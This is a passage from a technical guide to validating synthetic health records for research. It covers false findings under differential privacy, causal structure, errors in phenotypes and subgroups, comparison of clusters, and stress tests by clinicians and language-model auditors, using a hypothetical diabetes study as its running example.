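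Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Does differentially private synthetic data lead to synthetic discoveries?*, measured how often tests on synthetic data find differences that don't exist in the population. They simulated two groups from the same distribution, generated synthetic data with five differentially private methods, and applied the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether two groups differ. A valid test would find a difference in at most 5% of cases. With four of the five methods, the test exceeded that rate, often by a wide margin.

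In one example, the original 500 records showed no sign of a difference between two groups, with a p-value of 0.90. In synthetic data made from them with the perturbed histogram method, at an ε of 0.1, the p-value was 0.00002. This method counts the patients in each band of values, adds separate random noise to each count, and sets negative counts to zero. When there are few real patients per band, the noise can easily add patients mostly at high values in one group and mostly at low values in the other.

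More source data helped two of the methods. With 20,000 records, the perturbed histogram and Private-PGM, which fits a model to noisy tables of one or two variables, came close to 5% false findings at an ε of 1. MWEM was still above 5% at an ε of 10. The private adversarial network produced more false findings as the researchers relaxed its privacy protection, which suggests that noise was not its main problem.

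The exception was the smoothed histogram, which adds the same amount, 2m/ε, to every count, where m is the number of synthetic patients. This blurs both groups equally, but it also reduces the power to detect real differences. Montoya Perez and colleagues also compared body mass index in people with and without heart disease, using 24 bands for each group and 20,000 source records. For 500 synthetic patients at an ε of 1, the method adds 1,000 to each of the 48 counts. The 48,000 imaginary patients then outnumber the 20,000 real ones, and a true difference mostly disappears. The test detected the difference acceptably often only at an ε of 5 or more, with at least 500 synthetic patients.

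Combining replicas is less attractive with differentially private data. Making several datasets usually means dividing the privacy budget between them, so each one is noisier (*Inference With Combining Rules From Multiple Differentially Private Synthetic Datasets*, 2024). *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) describes a generator that accounts for the privacy noise when it estimates its own uncertainty, so an analyst can combine several of its datasets with Rubin's rules.

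The diabetes team might do better not to use the synthetic data for its final tests. Montoya Perez and colleagues also ran a private version of the Mann-Whitney test directly on the original records, and it kept false findings near 5% at every level of privacy. A data holder can run such tests for researchers without releasing any records, although each test uses up some of the privacy budget.

### Four generators and a known causal structure

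Even a correct p-value cannot show whether the drug causes the harm. To find out, researchers often draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and use it to decide which other variables to adjust for. Nobody knows the true graph for real patients, so Kuo and colleagues compared their four generators on a simulated cohort.

*PRIME-CVD* (2026) describes that cohort of 50,000 adults, which its designers made for teaching. They drew a causal graph by hand, set its parameters from Australian health statistics, and simulated all the adults from it, so the "real" data in the comparison are also artificial. About 4% of the adults have a cardiovascular event within five years.

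Kuo and colleagues fitted a Cox model to each dataset to estimate hazard ratios, which are the rate of events in people with a given characteristic divided by the rate in people without it. They then tested each model's predictions on the original cohort, separately for each fifth of the population by social disadvantage, using the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. They also ran a search algorithm that adds and removes arrows to find the graph that best fits the data.

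| Generator | Hazard ratios | Error in calibration slope, by fifth | Graph distance (median) | Share of links also in the reference graph (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial network | Broadly right | 0.15 to 0.35 | 18 | 41% |
| Adversarial network with autoencoder | Broadly right | 0.58 to 0.99 | 26 | 30% |
| Diffusion model | Several much too large | 0.22 to 0.80 | 32 | 29% |
| Masked model | Broadly right | 0.04 to 0.45 | 16 | 46% |

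A Cox model fitted to the original cohort was off by at most 0.08. The graph distance counts the pairs of variables with a missing link, an extra link or an arrow pointing the wrong way. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and even the best generator typically led the algorithm to a different answer for about a third of them. Most of the errors were extra links, which someone searching for associations might have reported as discoveries.

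Training penalized all four generators for getting correlations between variables wrong, but this evidently was not enough to preserve the graph. The masked model may have done best because it starts from an existing record and rewrites parts of it.

The paper's claim that all four generators reproduced the single variables is generous. Kuo and colleagues judged this mainly by looking at plots. According to their appendix, the diffusion model's patients had a median age 10 to 12 years too high in every fifth, and a median body mass index 7 to 9 units too high. Comparing simple averages would have exposed this model, which also had the worst hazard ratios. The adversarial network shows that levels and associations can fail separately. Its median systolic blood pressure was 12 to 21 mmHg too low, but its hazard ratios were broadly right.

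The reference graph is the one the algorithm found in the simulated cohort, and it may differ from the graph the designers drew. The distances therefore measure whether synthetic data lead to the same conclusion as the source data, and that conclusion could be wrong. Results from one tidy cohort also cannot show how large the errors would be in hospital records, which have missing values and less regular relationships and are probably harder to reproduce.

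### Why adjustment can fail

Amad, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data*, divide a dataset about a treatment into three parts. With X for patients' characteristics, A for the treatment and Y for the outcome,

P(X, A, Y) = P(X) × P(A | X) × P(Y | A, X)

The first part describes who the patients are, the second how doctors choose whom to treat, and the third what happens to patients with and without treatment. A generator has to preserve all three. In this invented example, doctors prefer a harmless drug for people whose kidneys already filter poorly:

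| Patients | Share of all patients | On the drug | Kidney failure on the drug | Kidney failure off the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low filtration | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Normal filtration | 80% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 12.8% | 3.8% |

Overall, kidney failure is more than three times as common among patients on the drug. Adjusting for filtration removes the whole difference. If a generator keeps the bottom row but assigns filtration at random, adjusting for filtration changes nothing, and the harmless drug still appears to triple the risk.

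General quality scores are poor at detecting this. Amad and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that as the number of background characteristics grows, those characteristics dominate a common measure of distance between datasets, and the measure loses the ability to distinguish two generators that differ only in treatment or outcome.

Their own system, STEAM, generates the three parts in sequence. In one test on real pregnancy data with simulated outcomes, an ordinary autoencoder and its STEAM version both scored 0.90 on how realistic the patients' characteristics were. But the STEAM version reduced the error in treatment effects for individual patients, measured against estimates from the source data, from 4.5 to 2.3. The user has to specify which column is the treatment, so STEAM suits a study of one drug better than an open search across hundreds. It also cannot supply a characteristic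 that the hospital never recorded.

### The order of checks

The hospital group can compare each shortlisted association in the synthetic and source data and return only the estimates. *Should we synthesize more than we need* defines measures for the first three checks below. Suppose the odds ratio for a drug and kidney failure is 1.5 in the source data (95% interval 1.2 to 1.9) and 1.7 in the synthetic data.

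1. **Sign.** Both estimates must point the same way. Here both suggest harm. This check comes first because it is the cheapest and a failure ends the matter, as it would for many of the rare pairs in the Andalusian data.
2. **Size.** The synthetic estimate should fall within the source interval, and 1.7 does. The team should also decide beforehand how large a difference would change its conclusion, because a wide source interval is easy to hit.
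3. **Interval.** Ordinary software would report about 1.58 to 1.83 for the synthetic data, which excludes the source estimate of 1.5. Multiplying the standard error by 3.32 gives 1.34 to 2.16, which includes it. If the corrected interval still barely overlaps the source interval, the generator is probably biased for this association.
4. **Subgroup.** The team repeats the first three checks in the groups that matter, such as women and people with low filtration. As Amad and colleagues point out, a correct average effect can conceal entirely wrong effects in subgroups. An odds ratio of 1.5 overall could come from strong harm in women and none in men, while the synthetic data show moderate harm in both.
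5. **Adjustment set.** The team lists the characteristics that could influence both the prescription and the outcome, such as age, earlier filtration and blood pressure. The hospital group then adds them to the model one at a time in both datasets. If adding earlier filtration takes the odds ratio from 1.5 to 1.0 in the source data but leaves it at 1.7 in the synthetic data, the generator has lost the reason doctors chose the drug, and the team should drop the finding.

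## Testing phenotypes and patient subgroups

Splitting an association by subgroup only helps if each group in the synthetic data contains the right patients. If a written rule defines the group, the team needs to check which records meet it. For a group found by clustering, the team must also check whether it exists outside the synthetic data.

### How a small error fills a rare cohort

Suppose the diabetes team defines a fast decliner as someone whose kidney filtration at least halves within two years. In 1,000 of the 100,000 synthetic records, the whole history fits this definition. Of the other 99,000, 0.5% meet it only because of a contradictory entry, such as one filtration result of 12 beside a normal creatinine. The definition therefore selects 1,495 records, 495 of them (about a third) wrongly.

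The same error rate does little harm to a common phenotype. If a share p of patients truly fit the rule and a share e of everyone else meets it by mistake, the false share of the cohort is

e(1 − p) / [p + e(1 − p)]

With e at 0.5%, this gives:

| Records that truly fit, out of 100,000 | Records that meet the rule by mistake | False share of the cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 400 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 475 | 9% |
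| 1,000 | 495 | 33% |
| 100 | 500 | 83% |

Wrong filtration values in 495 records out of 100,000 would lower the Kolmogorov-Smirnov score by at most 0.005.

Checking the size of the cohort is not enough either. Suppose the generator also spoils the records of 495 true fast decliners, for example by leaving out their later tests. The rule then selects 505 true cases and 495 false ones, which add up to the correct total of 1,000.

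### Comparing the cohort with real patients

The hospital group can run the same rule on the source data and return only totals. Besides the size of the cohort, the team needs its overlap with neighbouring diagnoses, its age and sex profile, and its outcomes. These invented figures show what the cohort of 1,495 might look like if the false members resemble the average patient:

| | Real fast decliners | Synthetic fast decliners | All patients |
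|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all records | 1.0% | 1.5% | – |
| Earlier acute kidney injury | 30% | 22% | 5% |
| Average age | 68 | 65 | 60 |
| Women | 40% | 43% | 48% |
| Kidney failure within five years | 40% | 28% | 4% |

In each of the last four rows, the synthetic cohort is about a third of the way from the real fast decliners to the average patient. This suggests that the rule is selecting ordinary patients by mistake. If only the share of women differed, a more likely explanation would be that the generator had distorted that one characteristic.

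Acute kidney injury is a sudden and often temporary loss of kidney function, so it can meet the same rule as a lasting decline. If acute injury were much more common in the synthetic cohort than in the real one, the team might be studying a different disease.

Published figures are a weaker substitute for the source data because they may use a different rule, as the two diabetes estimates from Indianapolis did. The team should also ask whether anyone deliberately changed the proportions. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, a review of 37 studies, reports that researchers often produced class-balanced cohorts, which have equal numbers of people with and without a condition. Prevalence in such data reflects the designers' choice. Even without balancing, a rare phenotype needs a closer check than a common one, because the Andalusian data had large errors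 for conditions with a prevalence below 5%.

### Groups that shrink or disappear

A synthetic cohort can match the real one overall and still misrepresent women or an ethnic minority. Kuo and colleagues found that all four of their generators reproduced the frequency of categories, such as having diabetes, less accurately within fifths of social disadvantage than across the whole cohort. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, recommends calculating quality scores separately for each subgroup.

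It is hard to predict which groups a generator will misrepresent. *MedEqualizer* (2025) compares three adversarial networks trained on the same American intensive-care records. CTGAN produced far too few White survivors, especially older women. HealthGAN got the same groups nearly right, and MedGAN produced enough of them or too many. Designing for fairness doesn't remove the problem. The language-model generator in *FairTabGen* (Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues, 2025) improved one measure of fairness by 50%, but the mix of racial groups in its output was still skewed.

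Synthetic data can omit small categories. In an article on PsyPost, the researcher Ericka Johnson describes a synthetic version of the 1990 US census that included only 31 of the 40 countries of origin in the original data. Her team restored the missing nine after noticing the problem.

Even after every category has been restored, combinations of categories can still be wrong. Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson (2025), in *The ontological politics of synthetic data*, use the term "intersectional hallucinations" for false relationships between attributes in a synthetic table. For example, a dataset could have the right numbers of women, of Bangladeshi patients and of people on insulin, but only half as many Bangladeshi women on insulin as the source data. Lee and colleagues argue that such errors are inherent, because a synthetic dataset has to differ somewhere from the original. This is a convincing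 reason to expect errors in some combinations, but any particular combination could still be correct. A data holder can check the few that a study depends on, and Lee and colleagues also say that someone has to decide which ones are essential.

Patients written by a language model may be worse in this respect. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) compares simulated survey answers with those of real groups defined by up to three characteristics. The models could reflect only one or two characteristics at once.

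Small subgroups limit what any generator can do. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) crosses four age bands, two sexes and four ethnic groups to make 32 subgroups. If the diabetes team's 10,000 source patients were split evenly among these, each would contain about 312 people, including three fast decliners. A generator that reproduced those three closely might also compromise their privacy. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, privacy attacks succeed most where a generator has fitted its source data too closely, which happens disproportionately in underrepresented groups. The team should not report results from synthetic data for groups this small.

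### How a generator changes clusters

Clustering algorithms group patients who are similar, so a generator that makes patients more or less alike can change the groups.

A generator that produces too little variation can make patients seem to fall into two distinct types. Suppose two equally large groups lose filtration at average rates of 2 and 5 units a year, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart, and a graph of everyone's rate has a single peak, because two groups like these produce a second peak only when their averages are more than 2 standard deviations apart. If a generator reduces the standard deviation to 1.2, the averages are 2.5 standard deviations apart and a second peak appears. In Kuo and colleagues' comparison, the diffusion and masked models both produced too little variation in body mass index and blood pressure.

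Noise has the opposite effect. If privacy noise raised the standard deviation to 3, the averages would be only one standard deviation apart, and an algorithm could easily merge the groups.

A generator can also create a false subgroup. Adversarial networks are prone to mode collapse, in which the network repeatedly produces the same few kinds of patient. A clustering algorithm will find a dense group wherever these near-copies accumulate, even if they all derive from a handful of people at one clinic. Mode collapse also drops other kinds of patient from the data, especially those in rare groups.

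### Known phenotypes and missing patients

Shu, Knight and colleagues (2026) report the most recent favourable evidence on phenotypes in *Evidence-Conditioned Completion and Synthesis of Electronic Health Records*. They compared their diffusion-based generator, EHRDiB, with eight others on hospital visits from MIMIC-IV, a public database from Boston. For each generator, they trained classifiers on synthetic visits to recognise ten principal diagnoses and seven phenotypes defined by groups of diagnosis codes. They removed the defining codes from the inputs and tested the classifiers on real visits.

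In the table, the gap is the AUROC lost by training on synthetic visits instead of real ones. Coverage is the share of small neighbourhoods around real visits that contain at least one synthetic visit. Spread is the average distance between synthetic visits divided by the average distance between real ones, so 1 is ideal.

| Generator | Gap, ten diagnoses | Gap, seven phenotypes | Coverage | Spread |
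|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRDiB (with calibrated thresholds) | 0.005 | 0.039 | 98% | 0.97 |
| EMR-WGAN (adversarial network) | 0.012 | 0.041 | 17% | 2.57 |
| TabDiff (diffusion model) | 0.041 | 0.051 | 57% | 1.04 |
| MVAE (autoencoder) | 0.038 | 0.127 | 81% | 0.74 |

EHRDiB's results are good evidence that a generator can preserve known phenotypes within a single visit. But EMR-WGAN did almost as well on the seven phenotypes while covering only 17% of the neighbourhoods, so a classifier can recognise known phenotypes even when the synthetic data lack many kinds of patient. Mode collapse alone does not explain EMR-WGAN's low coverage, because its synthetic visits were 2.6 times as far apart as real ones. Many of the synthetic visits probably lay where there are few real patients. Coverage also depended on the data, since the same method covered 87% of neighbourhoods in records from Duke Health.

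AUROC can be falsely reassuring when a condition is rare. Shu and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged patients have the condition. The gap on this measure for the seven phenotypes was 0.095 for EHRDiB and 0.096 for EMR-WGAN.

The diabetes team could not use these results to justify a search for fast decliners. EHRDiB generates single visits, so it cannot show a decline over years, and the test covered only phenotypes that researchers had already defined. The results have no confidence intervals. The comparison also favored EHRDiB, because it creates each synthetic visit from part of a real one and the other generators did not receive matching information. Supplying more of each real visit also weakened privacy. When Shu and colleagues raised the average share from 20% to 50%, the AUROC of an attack that guesses whose records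 trained the generator rose from 0.52 to 0.60.

### Comparing clusters across replicas

A direct test is to cluster real and synthetic records separately and see whether the same groups appear. The hospital group would have to run it:

1. Set aside some real patients before training the generator. If the generator has already used everyone, patients who joined later can serve.
2. Cluster the source data and each of several replicas separately, with the same variables, algorithm and method of choosing the number of clusters. Pooling real and synthetic records would hide a missing group, because the real records would supply it.
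3. Assign every set-aside patient to the nearest cluster in each result. This step is necessary because the adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of the same people, and a replica contains different people from the source data.
4. Match each source cluster to the replica cluster that contains most of the same set-aside patients. If none contains at least half of them, record the source cluster as lost. Forcing every cluster into a pair can make poor matches look like agreement, as may have happened with the gamma group in the Indian sepsis study.
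5. Report the adjusted Rand index for each replica, then the size, defining features and outcomes of each matched pair.

The adjusted Rand index considers every possible pair of patients. Two groupings agree on a pair if both put the two patients together or both keep them apart. If R is the share of pairs on which they agree and E is the share expected by chance, given the sizes of the clusters, the index is

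(R − E) / (1 − E)

Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

This index can stay high even when a small group disappears. Suppose the source clusters contain 50%, 30%, 19% and 1% of patients, and the 1% are the fast decliners. A replica reproduces the first three clusters perfectly but merges the fast decliners into the largest. The index is still 0.98, even though the replica has lost the one group the team was looking for. The fifth step therefore includes the size and outcomes of every cluster.

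Like the quality scores, this index needs a ceiling, calculated by clustering two random halves of the source data separately and comparing the results. If the halves' clusters agree at only 0.60, a replica's score of 0.55 is close to the best that can be expected.

### Clusters in real data may be unproven too

Even perfect agreement would show only that the real and synthetic data give the same groups. Harrell (2024), a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, argues in *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters* that patient clustering has become a "fad" and that researchers seldom validate the clusters they find. He criticizes a well-known study that reported five subtypes of diabetes, which he thinks are probably just an inefficient way of sorting patients by risk. He cites a comparison in which models that predicted outcomes directly from patients' characteristics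 did better than the subtypes.

His underlying objection is that an algorithm set to find groups will divide a continuum into them. He cites a demonstration in which the clusters merely separated people over 65 from people under 65.

One of the tests Harrell proposes checks whether clusters are compact. For more than four-fifths of patients, the distance to the centre of their own cluster should be less than one-fifth of the typical distance between centres. This is very strict when there are many variables, because small differences from the centre add up across them. With 29 independent variables, as many as the sepsis study used, the centres would have to be about 30 standard deviations apart, and few published phenotypes could meet that requirement.

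His other tests are easier to apply. To check stability, researchers repeat the clustering on random resamples of the patients and let the number of clusters vary. To check whether the clusters carry useful information, they predict an outcome from cluster membership, then add each patient's distance from every cluster centre as a predictor. If the distances improve the prediction much, the labels have discarded information. Cluster membership should also improve a prediction based on known risk factors.

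The hospital group should run these tests on the source data first. If the clusters are unstable or add nothing beyond known risk factors, a replica that matches them only reproduces an arbitrary division. Stable clusters that overlap can still be useful if each patient receives a probability of belonging to each one, as in the asthma study.

### Eight groups from 944 patients

The boldest claim for synthetic clusters concerns myelodysplastic syndromes, a family of blood cancers. In *Synthetic Data Generation by Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Research and Precision Medicine in Hematology*, D'Amico, Dall'Olio and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial network on 944 patients whose data had been available since 2014. They report that the synthetic cohort, "300% augmented", anticipated both a molecular classification later developed from 2,043 real patients and a prognostic score based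 on 2,957.

*Synthetic Data Generation By Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Translational Research*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that the researchers used hierarchical Dirichlet clustering, which can choose the number of groups from the data, and found "the same 8 subgroups" as in the larger real cohort.

This suggests that a generator trained on 944 patients can preserve eight genetic groups. It is much weaker evidence that the synthetic data made an earlier discovery possible. The generator learned about those patients' mutations only from their real records, so clustering the real records directly might have revealed the same eight groups in 2014. Neither abstract mentions this comparison, gives an adjusted Rand index, or reports the sizes of the matched groups. The researchers also knew the eight groups in advance and had already made and scored a synthetic copy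 of the 2,043-patient cohort, which could have influenced how they set up the later experiment.

*Molecular taxonomy of myelodysplastic syndromes and its clinical implications*, based on real patients, identified 16 groups rather than eight. It confirmed five well-known groups, added evidence for three others and described eight new ones. The groups ranged from 14% of patients down to 0.5%, and 0.5% of the 944 patients would be about five people.

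No independent team appears to have repeated the clustering experiment. Eckardt, Bornhäuser and Middeke (2026) write in *Next-generation synthetic trials in hematology with generative artificial intelligence* that the work suggests researchers could have found the prognostic score in an augmented cohort. They also warn that no generator can create a group of patients "from thin air" if it has too few real ones to learn from. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Mimicking clinical trials with synthetic acute myeloid leukemia patients* (2024), used data on 1,606 people with a related cancer. Its synthetic patients had realistic survival curves, but it did not test clusters.

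Some work on these diseases is circular. An entry in *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research describes validating a prognostic index on 5,000 synthetic patients generated from 927 real ones. Such a test can show whether the generator preserved the index's performance in those 927 people, but not whether the index works for anyone else.

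### A synthetic discovery cohort and real tumours

A study of colon cancer did compare its synthetic clusters with real patients. Elamin, Elbashir and Adam (2026), in *AI-Driven Multi-Omics Integration of Synthetic Colon Adenocarcinoma*, simulated 425 tumours with five types of molecular data. They drew the values from published distributions and gave most of the tumours one of four known subtypes. They then tried to recover the subtypes by clustering:

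| Tumours | Number | Adjusted Rand index against the known subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 425 | 0.90 |
| Real, from the Cancer Genome Atlas | 186 | 0.28 |
| Real, from a second cohort | 104 | 0.13 |

Testing the clusters' stability did not reveal this drop. When Elamin and colleagues clustered random samples, each containing 80% of the synthetic tumours, the average agreement between the results was 0.93. The diabetes team could likewise find a cluster that is very stable in its synthetic records but barely exists in real patients.

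The drop may be smaller for data from a trained generator. The simulated tumours matched real ones on single variables but, as the researchers acknowledge, did not fully reproduce missing values, the variety of real tumours or the relationships between types of data. A generator trained on patient data would preserve some of these features. The clustering method may also explain part of the drop, because the method that scored 0.90 was weakly supervised, while Elamin and colleagues describe the clustering of the real tumours as unsupervised.

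One finding did hold in both the synthetic and the Cancer Genome Atlas tumours: cancer stage predicted survival and the clusters did not. The researchers say this agreement strengthens their confidence, but it adds little because the link between stage and survival in simulated patients can only have come from the simulation's settings.

Elamin and colleagues also report that one method put 422 of the 425 synthetic tumours into a single cluster, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.32. They rightly conclude that researchers should check cluster sizes as well as scores. However, the index's formula gives such a lopsided grouping a score of almost zero, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.

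### Testing the clustering algorithm

Synthetic clusters are easier to justify when they are used to test an algorithm, because the tester knows which group each patient belongs to. *ClustEHR* (Alexander, Alexander and Denaxas, 2022) describes a tool that uses Synthea to generate patients in known groups. The user chooses the number and size of the groups, how many irrelevant variables to include and how distinct the groups are. For example, separating people with dementia from people with COPD is easier than separating people with emphysema from people with chronic bronchitis, which are both forms of COPD. As expected, k-means was significantly more accurate when the groups were more distinct.

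The diabetes team could use such a tool to test its algorithm before searching for fast decliners. It could plant a group of 100 among 10,000 simulated patients and count how often the algorithm finds them, then run the algorithm on simulated patients with no groups and count how often it reports some anyway. If the algorithm cannot find a planted group of that size, the team has little reason to search the replicas for a real one. Finding the planted group would show only that the algorithm works on groups that distinct, and real fast decliners may be harder to tell apart from other patients.

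## Running a stress test with clinicians

Every check so far relies on a rule or comparison devised in advance. Clinicians can also find faults that nobody anticipated, such as a course of treatment that no doctor would have continued. A stress test is a structured search by experts for errors that would change the conclusion drawn from the data. It can fail badly if the experts look for the wrong thing.

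### Three clinicians and 40 patient histories

*From Statistical Fidelity to Clinical Consistency* (Zhou, Catic and colleagues, 2026) describes Coogee, a transformer trained on the records of 146,377 patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. Coogee builds each patient's history from nearly 32,000 possible events, including diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and blood tests. It treats each medical code as a single unit, so it cannot produce a code that does not exist. The researchers used it to generate 18,071 synthetic patients.

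The synthetic data closely matched the real data on statistical measures. R² was 0.99 for the frequencies of individual codes and 0.94 for pairs of codes in the same visit, where 1 is a perfect match.

Three clinicians then each read 20 real and 20 synthetic histories without knowing which were which, and scored their realism from 1 to 10. This took each clinician 5 to 30 hours. They found inconsistencies in 45% to 60% of the synthetic records. One reviewer also scored exactly 60% of them below 6, so the range may count low scores rather than itemised errors. With only 20 synthetic records per clinician, the true share with inconsistencies could be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths.

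Two of the clinicians judged whether the diagnoses, tests and treatments formed a believable story. On average, they scored the real records 1.3 and 1.5 points higher than the synthetic ones, but the scores overlapped so much that neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.09). The third clinician checked the records against rules, such as whether the anion gap, a figure calculated from the salts in the blood, was within a plausible range. This reviewer gave a passing score of 6 or more to all 20 real records but only 8 of the 20 synthetic ones.

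The narrative readers did notice that depression and nicotine dependence kept recurring across the synthetic records. Their test was also weak, because with only 20 records of each kind, a true difference as large as the one they found would reach significance less than half the time. Only one person checked rules, so we can't tell whether the result came from the method or the reviewer. Still, the gap between 20 out of 20 and 8 out of 20 is large enough that rule-checking is the better place to start.

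The paper's showcase record supports this. It describes an elderly woman having heart bypass surgery, and it earned an average of 7.7 out of 10 from clinicians and language models combined. A clinician praised the way her haemoglobin fell after the operation and a diagnosis of anaemia followed. But one of her blood samples has a pH of 7.89, which is far above the normal range of 7.35 to 7.45 and rarely survivable. It also contradicts the rest of the sample. Blood chemistry follows the equation

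pH = 6.1 + log₁₀[bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure)]

and the other values in that sample imply a pH of about 7.52. Her five other samples satisfy the equation to within 0.02. Coogee stores each laboratory value as one of ten bands and then picks a number at random within the band, which may be how an extreme value entered an otherwise consistent record. A one-line rule would have caught it.

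### What changed after an automated audit

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether three language models could do the reviewing. All three scored the real records significantly higher than the synthetic ones. Their agreement with the rule-checking clinician, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 is perfect), was 0.34 for GPT-5, 0.56 for Gemini-3-Pro and 0.61 for Qwen-3-Max. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.5 is poor and one between 0.5 and 0.75 is moderate, though Zhou and colleagues call the agreement high. Part of it may arise because the models and the clinician all scored real records higher, and they could still disagree about which synthetic records were faulty.

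The researchers then had a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, score the synthetic histories and discarded any below 7. The clinicians and the three larger models repeated the blinded review with a sample of the remaining histories. In this table, the effect size is the gap between the average real and synthetic scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Reviewer | Real records, round 1 → 2 | Synthetic records, round 1 → 2 | Effect size, round 1 → 2 |
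|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 (narrative) | 7.45 → 6.45 | 6.15 → 6.00 | 0.59 → 0.18 |
| Clinician 2 (narrative) | 6.30 → 5.50 | 4.80 → 4.05 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Clinician 3 (rules) | 8.10 → 6.90 | 5.60 → 5.80 | 1.60 → 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 6.25 → 6.10 | 4.80 → 5.15 | 1.13 → 0.71 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 8.25 → 8.05 | 4.85 → 5.75 | 1.50 → 0.88 |
| Qwen-3-Max | 7.50 → 7.15 | 5.30 → 6.70 | 1.11 → 0.20 |

The rule-checker's effect size fell by more than half, mostly because the real records scored worse. Their average dropped by 1.2 points, while the synthetic average rose by 0.2. If the real records had kept their first-round scores, the effect size would have been about 1.5.

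The audit did not change the real records, so something else must have lowered their scores. The clinicians may have become stricter, in which case the audit may have helped more than the rise of 0.2 indicates, because the synthetic records were judged against a tougher standard. Or the real records in the second round may have been less convincing, and the audit achieved little. Including some unaudited synthetic records in the second round would have shown which explanation was right.

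The rule-checker accepted 13 of the 20 audited synthetic records, up from 8 of 20. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

The language models' scores are better evidence that the audit worked. Their scores rose for synthetic records but barely changed for real ones. The rise was largest for Qwen-3-Max, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be inflated because Qwen-3-Max belongs to the same family as the auditor. But GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro also gave higher scores, so the audit must have removed some faults that unrelated models can detect, although the surviving records may still have others.

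An audit can also remove the patients that a discovery team needs. Prediction of length of stay was slightly worse with the audited data than with real data (AUROC 0.74 against 0.77), which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the auditor removing extreme stays. The auditor's instructions list "odd medication choices" as an example of a fault that warrants a score of 5 or 6, which is below the cutoff. The audit could therefore remove a patient whose unusual prescription led to unexpected harm.

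Anyone offered audited synthetic data should ask what share of real records the same audit would reject. GPT-5 gave the real records an average score of 6.25 in the first round, so it would probably have rejected many of them if it had been the auditor with the same cutoff of 7.

### What language-model auditors miss

*MeditronFO* (2026) compares a clinician with two language models item by item. The clinician audited 60 synthetic medical questions and answers and flagged six factual errors and four unsafe recommendations. Each model found three of the errors and two of the unsafe recommendations. These numbers are too small to give a precise detection rate, and the items were not patient records, but a model that misses half of the unsafe recommendations cannot replace a clinician.

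The choice of auditor also matters. When the same two models screened synthetic case descriptions, Gemini 3.6 Flash flagged two to three times as many as Gemma-4-31B in most categories.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, is more favourable. It reports moderate to strong agreement between language models and experts in many settings, although agreement varies substantially with the task, the scoring guide and the model. It concludes that language models used as judges complement experts but do not replace them.

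A model can sort the records before a clinician reviews them. For *SynGP500* (2025), a set of 500 synthetic notes from Australian general practice, a language model flagged possible serious errors, and the author, a general practitioner, corrected the real ones. This saves a lot of reading, but the doctor checks only what the model flags, so a clinician should also read a random sample of the records that the model passed.

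### Why "does it look real?" is the wrong question

Many studies ask clinicians to guess whether a record is real. In *Synthetic Hospital*, ten physicians each judged five real and five synthetic charts, and 53% of their 100 guesses were correct, about what chance would give. Judgments made with 80% confidence were right only 52% of the time.

Before the comparison, the researchers converted the real charts, from MIMIC-IV, to the layout of the synthetic ones, because the headings alone could have revealed which were real. They also removed sections that only one kind of chart contained. The result therefore applies to trimmed charts, and it rests on only ten of them. It also doesn't show that the synthetic population is realistic, because the patients come from medical exam questions and *Synthetic Hospital* does not try to match the real frequency of diseases.

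Other studies have had mixed results. In *LusoClin*, Lopes and Félix (2026) asked medical professionals and students to judge Portuguese clinical notes. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports 707 blinded judgments of real and synthetic clinical encounters. Lai and colleagues had four physicians judge whether a human or an AI had written each record.

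| Study | Real records judged real | Synthetic records judged real |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Hospital* | 52% | 46% |
| Lai and colleagues | 75% | 61% |
| Lopes and Félix | 43% | 25% |
| *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* | 63% | 14% |

In all four, reviewers rejected at least a quarter of the real records. Lai and colleagues explain that their physicians rejected real records because they tended to attribute complete, logical records to humans and messy ones to AI, although real records are often messy. In the study of clinical encounters, reviewers recognized the synthetic cases by their polished language and perfect turn-taking, neither of which shows whether the medicine is right.

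The most worrying study for the diabetes team is one of kidney disease. In *Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records*, Ballyk, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed five kidney specialists 25 real and synthetic profiles, each with a few baseline measurements and three years of kidney filtration results. When a profile counted as realistic only if no specialist objected, 50% of the synthetic profiles passed, compared with 14% of the real ones.

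The specialists gave their highest ratings to records from the generator with differential privacy, but those records had lost most of the information about diabetes. A model trained on them to recognise diabetes had an AUROC of only 0.55 on real patients, compared with 0.73 for a model trained on real data. Real kidney function may fluctuate more than specialists expect, in which case they would be especially likely to reject real records of patients whose kidney function declines quickly.

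### A procedure for the diabetes data

The test needs real records, so the hospital group would have to run it, or admit the reviewers to a secure environment.

1. Choose reviewers for the intended use. This study needs a kidney specialist, a pharmacist and someone who knows how the hospitals enter their data, because many strange entries have administrative causes. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a similar choice for synthetic liver-cancer records, with three senior liver clinicians who each had at least ten years' experience.

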